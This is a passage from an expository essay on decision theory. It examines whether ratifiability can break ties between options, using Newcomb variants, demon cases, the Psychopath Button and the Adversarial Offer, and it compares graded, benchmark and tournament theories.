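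## What does ratifiability require, and when can it break a tie?

Ratifiability requires an agent to consult what it will believe once it has decided, rather than what it used to intend, as it does when it breaks ties in favour of an earlier plan. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the best-known version of EDT, added the idea to the second edition in 1983. He advised choosing on behalf of "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). Jeffrey meant this as a condition on every choice, tied or not, so whether it also makes a good tie-breaker is a separate question.

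### The condition, and what "regret" means

Jeffrey gave no formal definition. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, both use the one that became standard, and Halpern follows them. It takes the causal formula but replaces the agent's present credences with those it would have on learning its own choice. An option A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

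Σ P(K given A) × u(A, K) ≥ Σ P(K given A) × u(B, K), summed over every K.

Both sides use the same credences, P(K given A), and only the act differs. The right-hand side, written U(B given A), is the causal expected utility of B for an agent that has just learned it will do A. The left-hand side is then U(A given A), which equals A's evidential value V(A). EDT would compare V(A) with V(B), which uses the credences P(K given B), whereas ratifiability compares V(A) with U(B given A).

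The definition assumes that the agent gives A positive credence, since otherwise the conditional credences are undefined. Halpern notes that one can instead specify a set of credences for each act directly, without assigning probabilities to the acts.

Philosophers often say that an agent would regret an unratifiable choice. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, dates this regret to the moment when the agent becomes convinced that it will perform the act, before it learns the outcome. Somebody who backs a horse at good odds and loses may wish she had kept her money, but disappointment at a result has no bearing on ratifiability. By contrast, when the gene leads 90% of people to the wrong pill, the patient who picks on impulse has reason to regret her choice before she swallows anything or learns the result. As soon as she notices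 that she has picked A, she should think it 90% likely that she needs B, so A is now worth 1 to her and B is worth 9.

If choosing A gives the agent no evidence about K, then P(K given A) equals P(K), and A is ratifiable exactly when it has the highest causal expected utility. In such cases, every option tied for best under CDT is ratifiable, so ratifiability can break a tie only when choosing an option gives the agent evidence about K.

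### Why Jeffrey introduced it

Jeffrey's original theory recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and causal theorists persuaded him that this was a mistake. He did not want to fix it by adding causal notions to the theory, because he considered their absence one of its virtues. His proposal was what Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, calls a conservative revision of EDT. Such revisions aim to give the causal answers while keeping the theory's evidential spirit. Sobel contrasts them with the radical view that only a causal theory gets every such case right.

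Jeffrey relied on a difference between deciding and acting, which Rabinowicz (1985) sets out in *Om ratifikationismen* ("On ratificationism"). A person can make a final decision to take one box and still take both by mistake. So it makes sense to ask what taking both boxes would be worth to somebody who had decided on one. Jeffrey then made the screening-off assumption, that the decision is as good a sign of the predictor's forecast as the act is. Once the agent supposes that it has decided, the act gives no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

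With a ratifiability requirement, EDT's own formula yields the causal answer. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 95% of the time, if the agent decides to take one box, the million is there with probability 0.95 whichever act the agent then performs. Taking one box is therefore worth $950,000, and taking both is worth $951,000. If the agent decides to take both boxes, the figures are $50,000 and $51,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whichever decision the agent makes, so it is the only ratifiable decision.

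The assumption fails if the predictor also foresees slips. The act then remains evidence even after the agent has fixed its decision, and the old recommendation can return. Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey accepted the point and limited his maxim to cases where screening off holds. According to Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, criticism of the assumption eventually forced Jeffrey to give up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb problems, although many causal theorists had by then adopted it. In *Decision*, Jeffrey concedes that the criterion broke down in certain cases and argues instead that in a genuine decision, the agent's credences in outcomes given its acts stay constant while it deliberates. He says they shift in Newcomb's problem because the agent is finding out what sort of person it already is, and he concludes that the problem is not really a decision.

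Skyrms doubts that ratifiability was ever needed for Jeffrey's purpose. Stating it precisely requires a causal judgement about which states lie beyond the agent's influence, and anybody who has made that judgement can calculate causal expected utility directly. Supposing that a decision has been made also doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree. In Skyrms's Nice Demon example, a perfect predictor rewards agents for being predictable. A foreseen Act 1 yields 1, a foreseen Act 2 yields 2, and an unforeseen act yields nothing. The evidential values are 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout deliberation. But an agent that has settled on Act 1 is certain that the demon foresaw Act 1, so the causal values are then 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. For this agent, EDT ranks Act 2 higher and CDT ranks Act 1 higher right up to the act, even though both acts are ratifiable.

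### Skyrms's reading: an equilibrium of one agent

Skyrms holds that ratifiability is of lasting importance because it brings equilibrium into the theory of individual choice. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Similarly, an agent that knows it is doing a ratifiable act does not want to switch to another. He connects the two through the ratifiability lemma, a result about self-knowledge that depends on an assumption about ties.

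Suppose an agent is about to receive one of finitely many pieces of information. It knows that it will update on what it learns and then maximise causal expected utility. It also knows which act it will choose after each piece of information, including how it will break any tie. By the lemma, the agent is already certain that it will choose an act that is ratifiable now. To see why, suppose the agent learns that it will do A. It then learns only that it will receive one of the pieces of information that lead to A. Given each of these pieces, A is best or tied for best. An act that is best or tied for best in each of several exclusive cases is also best or tied for best given that one of them holds, so A has this status given that the agent does A.

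The "information" can come from thinking the matter over as well as from outside. In 1987 the economist Robert Aumann applied the same reasoning to games, where each player is uncertain about what the others will do. He showed that players with common knowledge of rationality reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each acts on private information and none would gain by acting differently on it. Aumann, too, had to assume that each player knows how she will break ties.

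Skyrms's Mean Demon shows why it matters whether an agent knows how it will break ties. The demon predicts perfectly. The agent loses 50 if it takes Act 1 and the demon foresaw it, 100 if it takes Act 2 and the demon foresaw it, and nothing if the demon did not foresee its act. An agent certain of taking Act 1 would expect to lose 50 and would prefer Act 2, while an agent certain of taking Act 2 would prefer Act 1. So no agent can be sure both which act it will take and that it will maximise expected utility. An agent that doesn't know how it will break ties can be sure of maximising, but only if its credence that it will take Act 1 is 2/3. Each act then has an expected utility of −33⅓, so either one maximises. If the agent learns which act it will choose, it will prefer the other, and the acts will no longer be tied.

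The problem arises because the demon's prediction is correlated with how the agent breaks the tie. If the agent broke ties by a process independent of the state, learning the result would tell it nothing new about the state, and the lemma's argument would still hold. Under the same condition, the choice of tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the agent's average payoff.

### Filter, complete criterion and tie-breaker

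An agent can put the condition to work before maximising, instead of maximising, or after it.

Harper uses ratifiability as a first filter, recommending that agents choose, from the ratifiable options if there are any, one with the highest causal expected utility. He calls this radical because it can exclude the option that CDT ranks highest. He defends it by arguing that anyone who commits to an unratifiable option gains evidence that the commitment is irrational. *Back to ratificationism?* mentions a variant that ranks the ratifiable options by U(A given A), the value of each option A on the supposition that the agent chooses it. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) uses the name "principled ratificationism" for a more minimal version, which says only that choosing an unratifiable option is never permissible. Every filter of this kind leaves only a poor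 option, or none, in some cases.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also gives filters some support from outside the usual disputes. Suppose a professor has predicted, with 60% reliability, whether you will look inside a white box before betting on a coin in a black one. If he expected you to look, he left the coin heads up. Looking is free, but the act of looking is evidence about which side of the coin is up. CDT, which ignores this evidence, can forbid acts of free learning that resemble this one. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under plausible assumptions, looking is always ratifiable when the only alternative is not to look, so the filter never forbids it.

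Rabinowicz reads Jeffrey as treating ratifiability as a complete criterion that replaces maximising, so a decision is correct if and only if it is ratifiable. Joyce's entry instead describes a two-stage procedure, in which the agent uses ratifiability as a filter to discard unratifiable acts and then maximises. In the Nice Demon case, both acts are ratifiable, so a complete criterion permits settling for 1 when 2 was available, while a filter followed by EDT requires Act 2.

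When ratifiability is used as a tie-breaker, the agent first maximises by whatever theory it follows and applies the ratifiability condition only if several options share the top score. Joyce states two "no regrets" principles. The strong one excludes any choice the agent knows it will regret, and the weak one excludes such a choice only if the agent has an alternative it would not regret. A tie-breaking principle is the weakest of the three, because it excludes the choice only if that alternative is also equally good.

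The table gives the verdicts for an agent that follows EDT. In the Newcomb cases, the clear box always contains $800, and the opaque box contains $1,000 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing.

| | Filter, then EDT | Complete criterion | EDT, then tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 95% accuracy | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
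| Nice Demon | Act 2 | Either act | Act 2 |

Even the weak demand is reasonable only if foreseeable regret can be a reason for or against an option. In *Ratifiability and stability*, Rabinowicz (1988) reports that he once gave such considerations some weight, though not decisive weight, but now thinks they give the agent no reasons for or against its options. If they had any weight, they would settle an exact tie, because there would be no difference in utility to outweigh. But a reason with weight should sometimes outweigh a small difference in utility too, and a rule that only breaks ties doesn't allow this.

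### A Newcomb case in which EDT ties

The 90% case in the table makes the difficulty concrete. It is an invented variant of Newcomb's problem, with the prizes set so that EDT is indifferent:

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900
- both boxes: 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 900

Suppose that the agent has chosen one box. Its credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.9. The opaque box alone is worth 900 and both boxes are worth 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 800 = 1,700, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Now suppose that the agent has chosen both boxes. Its credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.1. Both boxes are worth 900 and the opaque box alone is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option.

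So the condition can break an evidential tie, here in favour of the option that CDT already prefers. It cannot break every such tie. Harper discusses Death in Damascus, in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts such choices very well, waits in the city he expects the traveller to choose. EDT rates the two options equally, and neither is ratifiable, so ratifiability does not break the tie. A small bonus for staying, such as a visit to one's mother, would make EDT prefer Damascus, but staying would still be unratifiable.

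In the tied Newcomb case, people who take one box and people who take both average $900 each, so EDT ranks the two choices equally. The argument for breaking the tie by ratifiability is that an agent who leaves the clear box forgoes $800, whatever the opaque box contains. But if the $800 matters, it is odd that it should matter only in a tie. With a predictor of accuracy p, EDT's values are 1,000p for one box and 1,800 − 1,000p for both. At an accuracy of 90.001%, one-boxing is ahead by two cents, so an agent that uses ratifiability only in ties takes one box and forgoes a certain $800. Someone convinced by the causal argument should therefore want ratifiability as a filter, applied before values are compared, or CDT itself. The argument gives an unconvinced evidentialist no reason to take the clear box, even in a tie.

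If an agent is certain that it breaks this tie by taking both boxes, it can't establish that there was a tie, because the option it is sure to reject has no defined evidential value. An agent certain to break ties alphabetically has the same problem.

FDT ties in this case too, provided that the predictor gets its accuracy by modelling the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", the model agrees with it 90% of the time and the average payoff is $900. If the procedure outputs "both boxes", the average is again $900. (If the predictor relied instead on some inherited trait that doesn't model the decision, an FDT agent would treat the contents of the box as fixed and take both, just as it smokes in the lesion case.)

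An FDT agent has even less reason than an evidentialist to accept the verdict. The comparison of $1,700 with $900 holds the box's contents fixed as they probably are for a one-boxer while varying the agent's choice. Causal dominance relies on the same comparison. Harper defends it in games by arguing that the players choose independently, so the other player's chance of each move is the same whatever you do, even if you are certain that the move will match yours in a particular way. Under FDT, this independence fails when the other party runs or models the agent's procedure, because a different output would have come with a different prediction. By FDT's own standard, an agent that has learned that its output is "one box" re-evaluates the choice by asking what would have followed from the output "both boxes", and the answer is still $900. By that test, each option is ratifiable and the tie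 remains.

So under FDT, the causal version of ratifiability is acceptable only in the way alphabetical order is, as a means of choosing between options that FDT ranks equally. The case for ratifiability is slightly stronger, because an agent that mostly trusts FDT but is not certain that CDT is wrong would gain $800 by taking both boxes if CDT is right and would lose nothing if FDT is right. This is a good reason to take both, but it depends on doubt about decision theories, and an agent that takes it seriously should also give CDT a little weight in near-ties.

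### Why two options that tie under CDT pass or fail together

If a follower of CDT has only two options, with equal causal expected utilities, and gives each some positive credence, a short calculation shows that ratifiability cannot break the tie.

Let D(A) be the amount by which A beats B on the supposition that the agent chooses A, and D(B) the amount by which A beats B on the supposition that it chooses B:

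D(A) = Σ P(K given A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

D(B) = Σ P(K given B) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, following Gallow, calls D(A) the improvement news that A gives about itself. A is ratifiable if D(A) is zero or more, and B is ratifiable if D(B) is zero or less.

The agent will do either A or B, so its present credence in each state is an average of the two conditional ones: P(K) = P(A) × P(K given A) + P(B) × P(K given B). Putting this into the causal formula gives

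U(A) − U(B) = P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B).

In a tie, the left-hand side is zero, so the two terms on the right must cancel. This means the differences are either both zero or opposite in sign. Both options are ratifiable if both differences are zero, or if D(A) is positive and D(B) is negative. Neither is ratifiable if D(A) is negative and D(B) is positive.

The demons provide an example of each kind. With a credence of 2/3 in Act 1, the Nice Demon's two acts tie at 2/3. Act 1 beats Act 2 by 1 if the agent has chosen Act 1 and trails by 2 if the agent has chosen Act 2, and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. Both acts are therefore ratifiable. With the same credence, the Mean Demon's acts tie at −33⅓. Act 1 trails by 50 if the agent has chosen it and leads by 100 if the agent has chosen Act 2, so neither act is ratifiable. The same two kinds of tie arise for a patient who picks between the two pills on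 impulse. If she tends to pick the right pill, both are ratifiable, and if she tends to pick the wrong one, neither is. She can use ratifiability to decide whether to trust her impulses, but not to choose between the pills.

This result does not apply to the tied Newcomb case, because that case is not a tie under CDT. Two-boxing is better by 800 on either supposition, so its average advantage is also 800.

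If the agent is already certain that it will do A, a tie requires only that D(A) be zero, and the calculation no longer constrains B. B may then be unratifiable if we supply credences for it directly, as Halpern allows, but the agent has already broken the tie by becoming certain of A.

### Three options

With a third option, the cancellation can happen elsewhere. In the invented case below, a perfect predictor has foreseen the agent's choice, and the agent has a credence of 1/3 that she will choose each option.

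| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Choose B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Choose C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B tie for best, with expected utilities of (6 + 6 + 2)/3 = 4⅔ and (4 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4⅔, while C has 1. An agent that has chosen A expects 6 from it, compared with 4 from B and 1 from C, so A is ratifiable. An agent that has chosen B expects 4 from it but 6 from A, so B is not ratifiable. Neither is C. A is better than B by 2 whether the agent has chosen A or B. The two tie only because the agent might choose C, in which case B is better than A by 4.

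Here ratifiability breaks a causal tie, but the agent could have broken it by thinking a little longer. C is worse than A and B in every column, so an agent that expects to act rationally should not give it a credence of 1/3. If c is the credence in C, A's causal expected utility exceeds B's by 2(1 − c) − 4c = 2 − 6c. The difference is zero at c = 1/3, 0.8 at c = 0.2, and 2 at c = 0. Joyce argues that an agent should act on its causal expected utilities only when they take account of all its evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence about what it is likely to do. An agent that meets this condition will never face the tie. If c were slightly above 1/3, B would be strictly better by the agent's present credences, so ratifiability would not apply as a tie-breaker, though as a filter it would still select A.

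Further deliberation does not always break a tie in favor of the ratifiable option. Suppose that a left key and a right key each pay 4 whatever happens, while a lever pays 6 if the predictor foresaw the left key and nothing otherwise. The agent is equally inclined to press either key and sure that it won't pull the lever, so the keys tie at 4 and the lever is worth 3. An agent that has settled on the left key thinks that the lever would have paid 6, so the left key is unratifiable. An agent that has settled on the right key thinks that the lever would have paid nothing, so the right key is ratifiable. But the agent has no reason to change its credences, because the keys are tied and the lever stays worse than both as long as the credence in the left key is below 2/3. The derivation for two options does not apply, because the left key is unratifiable only because of a third option, the lever.

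This is the purest case for using ratifiability to break a tie under CDT, but it is also where the rule looks least useful, because the keys do exactly the same thing in every state. Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, states a condition of indifference, under which two such options are equally choiceworthy, and notes that every version of the demand for stability he considers conflicts with it. He also calls heeding that demand a form of "wishful acting". The right key passes the test only because pressing it would be a sign that the agent would gain nothing by pulling the lever instead.

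The rule can select between two equally good keys without implying that the left one is worse, as a defender might point out, but so can alphabetical order, which takes less calculation. If the agent finds it unpleasant to press the left key while thinking of the lever, the utilities should include that unpleasantness. Pressing the left key might then be worth 3.9, and the agent would press the right one without a tie-breaker.

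## What if only a bad option is ratifiable, or none is?

Requiring ratifiability could do no harm with the left and right keys, because both keys always pay the same. But an agent that filters every choice by ratifiability can lose a lot. Sometimes the only ratifiable option is the worst one available, and sometimes no option is ratifiable. Several philosophers have designed replacements for the filter to handle these cases, but these have problems too.

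### Two principles about regret

Joyce's strong "No Regrets" principle excludes every choice that you know you will regret. This can rule out every option, as it would for the traveller in Death in Damascus. Joyce rejects the principle because of cases like this. He argues that if you will regret whatever you do, there is nothing wrong with choosing something you will regret.

The weak principle applies only if you have an alternative you would not regret. It always permits at least one option, and it amounts to using ratifiability as a filter. But following it can leave you much worse off. In the invented case below, a perfect predictor has already foreseen which of three options you will take.

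| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Choose B | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Choose C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that has chosen A or B expects 90 but sees that the other of the two would have yielded 100. An agent that has chosen C expects 1 and sees that A and B would have yielded nothing. Only C is therefore ratifiable. The weak principle forbids A and B and leaves the agent with 1, although everyone who takes A or B receives 90.

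*Back to ratificationism?* credits Skyrms with raising this problem in 1984 and illustrates it with two boxes. If the predictor foresaw that you would open the black box, it holds $2 and the white box holds $1 million. If she foresaw that you would open the white box, it holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. You may also open neither box and receive one cent. If she foresaw that, both boxes are empty. Opening neither box is the only ratifiable option, even though anyone who opens a box can be sure of at least a dollar.

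Taking C is sensible for an agent that has firmly decided on C, because it has good evidence that A and B would pay nothing and it cannot change what the predictor has done. But the filter requires every agent to take C, including one that has not yet made up its mind and could still take A and receive 90.

An agent that uses ratifiability only to break ties avoids this loss. If it gives each prediction a credence of 1/3, A and B each have a causal expected utility of 190/3, or about 63.3, and C has 1. Under EDT, the values are 90, 90 and 1. Either way, A and B tie, and C is eliminated before the agent considers ratifiability. Since neither A nor B is ratifiable, the tie remains, and the agent can pick either and receive 90.

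### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) made the opposite problem, having no ratifiable option, central to the debate about CDT. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live among psychopaths than die.

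Suppose that of every 1,000 people offered the button, 50 press it and 950 refrain. Of those who press, 45 are psychopaths, and of those who refrain, 5 are. Refraining is worth 0, pressing is worth 10 to someone who is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth −90 to someone who is. Paul has no reason to think himself unusual, so he begins with a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath. The causal expected utility of pressing is then

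0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5,

which is better than refraining. But if Paul supposes that he has chosen to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80. If he supposes that he has chosen to refrain, his credence falls to 5/950, and pressing is worth about 9.47. Neither option is ratifiable. As Schwarz describes the predicament, the more Paul inclines towards one option, the more he should incline towards the other.

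Egan thinks that Paul clearly should refrain, and that CDT wrongly recommends pressing. EDT gets this case right, since it assigns pressing a value of −80 and refraining a value of 0, but Egan thinks it fails in the smoking lesion case, where it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure. The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) concludes that nobody has yet adequately formalized the intuitive advice to do what is most likely to bring about the best results.

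Causal theorists dispute Egan's account of CDT. The initial value of 5 is a weighted average of −80 (weight 0.05) and 9.47 (weight 0.95), so pressing looks good to Paul only because he thinks he probably won't press. Joyce replies that Paul should keep deliberating until his beliefs take account of his own inclinations.

Egan also considers lexical ratificationism, under which an agent takes the ratifiable option with the highest evidential value or, if no option is ratifiable, the option with the highest evidential value overall. Paul has no ratifiable option, so under this rule he follows EDT and refrains.

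The philosopher Anil Gupta gave Egan a counterexample with three options: smoking cigars, smoking cigarettes and not smoking. Cigar smokers tend to be people who would do better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers tend to be people who would do better with cigars. Both groups would do worse by not smoking. Only abstainers tend to be best off with their choice, so abstaining is the only ratifiable option. But someone who wants to smoke and can't decide between cigars and cigarettes has no good reason to abstain just because choosing either one suggests that the other would be better. The invented case with payoffs of 90 and 1 has the same pattern. Egan concludes that such examples refute every form of ratificationism, because a rule that prefers ratifiable options when any exist must choose the abstainer's option.

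### The Adversarial Offer

Nobody profits from Paul's mistake in pressing the button, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which the seller expects to profit from the buyer's mistake. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

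Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 holds $3 unless the seller predicted box 1, so it holds money with probability p₀ + p₂. Similarly, box 2 holds money with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining has an expected utility of $0, so under CDT the buyer should buy a box.

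If the buyer thinks each box is equally likely to be the predicted one, the boxes tie. But whichever he buys is 75% likely to be empty, so on average he receives 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses $0.25. An EDT buyer foresees this and declines to buy.

Ratifiability cannot break the tie between the boxes, because neither choice is ratifiable. If the buyer takes box 1, box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, so buying box 2 has an expected value of at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. The same holds for box 1 if he takes box 2. Declining is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who declines should think that the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes.

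The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time about which box the buyer takes, she can put $2.02 instead of $3 in the box she expects him to leave. A CDT buyer values at least one box at $1.01 or more and pays a dollar for it. The box he takes is full only 49% of the time, so he gets about $0.99 on average. He can avoid the loss only by being completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code.

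Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. A buyer who fixes a complete plan on Monday avoids this loss, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. But if the seller makes no offer on Monday, this buyer has only one decision to plan, and he still buys a box on Tuesday.

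One possible remedy is to use several sets of credences at once. In one set box 1 is probably empty, and in another box 2 is probably empty. If the buyer rates each option by the set that is worst for it, both boxes can have negative expected value, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every set. The drawback is that he turns down both bets even though at least one must pay off, which an agent with a single set of credences would never do at these prices. In the Adversarial Offer, however, turning both down saves him money.

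### Testing groups of options

Johan Gustafsson disagrees with Egan's conclusion that no form of ratificationism can work. In *A Note in Defence of Ratificationism* (2011), he develops a new version and argues that it gives the right answer in the Psychopath Button and both smoking cases.

Such a version could test groups of options. A group passes if, whichever of its members the agent has chosen, no option outside the group looks better than every option inside it. In the case with payoffs of 90 and 1, A and B pass as a pair, because an agent that chooses either one wishes only that it had chosen the other. C passes by itself. If the agent then takes the option with the highest evidential value from the passing groups, it takes A or B and receives 90.

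The rule must consider only the smallest groups that pass, meaning those that contain no smaller passing group. Otherwise it would reduce to EDT. The group of all the options always passes, because it leaves no option out, and the option with the highest evidential value in that group is the one EDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes by itself, so the rule recommends that. In the Psychopath Button, neither option passes by itself, so the rule compares both and recommends refraining.

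Another, simpler-looking repair fails because it selects the same options as EDT in every case, including Newcomb's problem. This rule allows an unratifiable option whenever no ratifiable option has a higher evidential value, and then selects the allowed option with the highest evidential value. The option that EDT ranks first is always allowed, so the rule always selects it.

The restricted group test does better than the original filter, but it fails in the Adversarial Offer. The two boxes pass as a pair, because a buyer who has taken either one wishes he had taken the other. Declining doesn't pass by itself, and a group that contains it passes only if it also contains both boxes. The smallest group that passes is therefore the two boxes, and the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

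One response is to return to EDT and try to correct it where it goes wrong. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for decisions in which an agent's conditional credences would mislead it, and sets those credences equal across the available choices. In Newcomb's problem, the million then has the same probability whichever choice the agent makes, so taking both boxes is better. In the button case, the agent can still use the ordinary evidential calculation. The proposal depends on whether there is a reason for the test to separate the two cases other than getting the intended answers.

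### Degrees of ratifiability

The filter treats an option that falls slightly short of an alternative the same as one that falls far short. David James Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* (2022) proposes that ratifiability comes in degrees. When there are two options, each option's margin is how much better or worse it would be than the other, supposing the agent chooses it. The agent should choose the option with the higher margin. Paul's margin is −80 for pressing and about −9.47 for refraining, so he should refrain.

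Barnett's graded rule doesn't always agree with Egan. Joyce discusses another of Egan's examples, in which you can shoot a tyrant. A brain lesion makes people miss but also gives many of them the nerve to shoot. Killing the tyrant is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 and doing nothing is worth 0. On Joyce's figures, 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who refrain. Given that you shoot, shooting is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, which is 5 less than refraining. Given that you refrain, shooting is worth 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 10 = 7.5, so refraining is worth 7.5 less. Shooting has the smaller shortfall, so you should shoot under Barnett's rule, while Egan holds that refraining is the only rational choice.

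A defender of the graded rule can reply that the stakes matter. If the punishment for missing were −20, shooting would trail by 12.5 and refraining by 6.25, so under the rule you should refrain. This reply is reasonable and fits the fact that Egan's verdict seems most obvious when pressing or shooting risks a catastrophe.

With three options, how to measure the margin is less clear. The simplest method compares each option with its best rival. In the case with payoffs of 90 and 1, A and B each trail their best rival by 10, while C leads by 1, so this method selects C, just as the filter does. A graded theory therefore needs a better way to combine several comparisons, and the next two theories each propose one.

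### Benchmarks and tournaments

Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013) starts from the idea that an agent should judge an option only against the other options in the same state. Having $1,000 when the opaque box is empty is a good result, because nothing better was available. For each state K, Wedgwood sets a benchmark b(K), which can be the average utility of the available options in that state. The score of an option is then

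B(A) = Σ P(K given A) × [u(A, K) − b(K)], summed over every K.

The theory uses EDT's credences but measures payoffs relative to the benchmark. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $500 more than the average in either state and taking one pays $500 less, so the theory recommends taking both. With only two options, the score is always half of Barnett's margin, so the two theories agree.

In the case with payoffs of 90 and 1, the benchmark is (90 + 100 + 1)/3 = 63⅔ if the predictor foresaw A or B, and ⅓ if she foresaw C. A and B therefore score 26⅓ each and C scores ⅔, so the theory leaves A and B tied and rules out C.

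The main worry about benchmarks is that an option nobody should take can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a perfect predictor pays as follows.

| | A predicted | B predicted | D predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Choose D | −1 | −9 | −3 |

If only A and B are available, the benchmarks are 2 and 1.5. A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, so the agent should choose A. D is worse than A and B in every column, but adding it lowers the benchmarks to 1 and −2. A then scores 3 and B scores 5, so the agent should switch to B, even though the only change is the addition of a worse option.

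Wedgwood responds by excluding from the benchmark any options that don't deserve serious consideration. That removes D, but the theory then depends on judging which options are serious before scoring them. Robert Bassett, in *A Critique of Benchmark Theory* (2015), objects that the theory ends up both accepting and rejecting the principle that irrelevant alternatives should make no difference.

Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) avoids a common benchmark by comparing options two at a time. In each contest, the agent works out how far A leads B supposing it chooses A, and how far B leads A supposing it chooses B. The option with the larger lead wins. In the case with payoffs of 90 and 1, A leads C by 89 when the agent chooses A, and C leads A by 1 when the agent chooses C, so A wins. B beats C in the same way, and A and B tie. In the previous example, D would lose every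 contest without affecting the one between A and B.

But pairwise contests can form a cycle, as when you play rock-paper-scissors against a predictor who makes the throw she foresees you making, with 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If you choose rock, she throws rock, and both rock and scissors would score 0. If you choose scissors, she throws scissors, and rock would have scored 1. Rock therefore beats scissors. By the same reasoning, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A tournament theory needs a further rule for ranking options in a cycle, and here the symmetry means that any fair rule will leave all three tied. If paper were not available, rock would win, so whether you should prefer rock to scissors again depends on what other options you have.

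These theories also recommend buying a box in the Adversarial Offer. When box 1 is compared with declining, box 1 does worse by $0.25 if the buyer chooses it, while declining does worse by at least $1.25 if he chooses that. Box 1 therefore wins, and box 2 beats declining in the same way. When options are scored against a benchmark, the benchmark is $0.33 if the seller predicted either box and $1.33 if she predicted no purchase. If the buyer declines, he probably faces the higher benchmark, so declining scores about −1.08, while each box scores at least −0.83 however the seller's mistakes are divided.

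| | Payoffs of 90 and 1 | Psychopath Button | Adversarial Offer | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | A or B | Refrain | Decline | One box |
| CDT, starting credences | A or B | Press | Buy either | Both boxes |
| Lexical ratificationism | C | Refrain | Decline | Both boxes |
| Smallest groups that pass | A or B | Refrain | Buy either | Both boxes |
| Benchmark theory | A or B | Refrain | Buy either | Both boxes |
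| Tournament theory | A or B | Refrain | Buy either | Both boxes |

Lexical ratificationism avoids being exploited by the seller only because it uses EDT when nothing is ratifiable. EDT gives the most profitable answer in every column, which an evidentialist will count in its favour. A causal theorist will reply that EDT also gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, whatever is in the opaque box.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, raises a more general objection to the graded approach: it conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose its best option. The conflict arises, for example, when an agent must pull one of two levers whose payoffs depend on what a perfect predictor foresaw. If she foresaw the left lever, the left pays 10 and the right pays 9. If she foresaw the right lever, the right pays 5 and the left pays nothing. An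 agent that pulls the left lever knows that it is the better one and receives 10. But the left lever is better by only 1 when the agent pulls it, while the right lever is better by 5 when the agent pulls that one, so the graded rule, benchmark theory and tournament theory all require the right lever, which pays 5.

A defender could grade options only when none of them is fully ratifiable. Both levers are ratifiable, so the agent would then be free to take the left one for 10. But in the case with payoffs of 90 and 1, C is fully ratifiable, so the options would not be graded and the agent would again have to take C. Benchmark and tournament theory avoid that result by forbidding C, but this also violates Spencer's platitude. The platitude doesn't require C, but it permits it, because an agent that takes C knows that A and B would have paid nothing.

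### Which objections apply to a tie-breaker?

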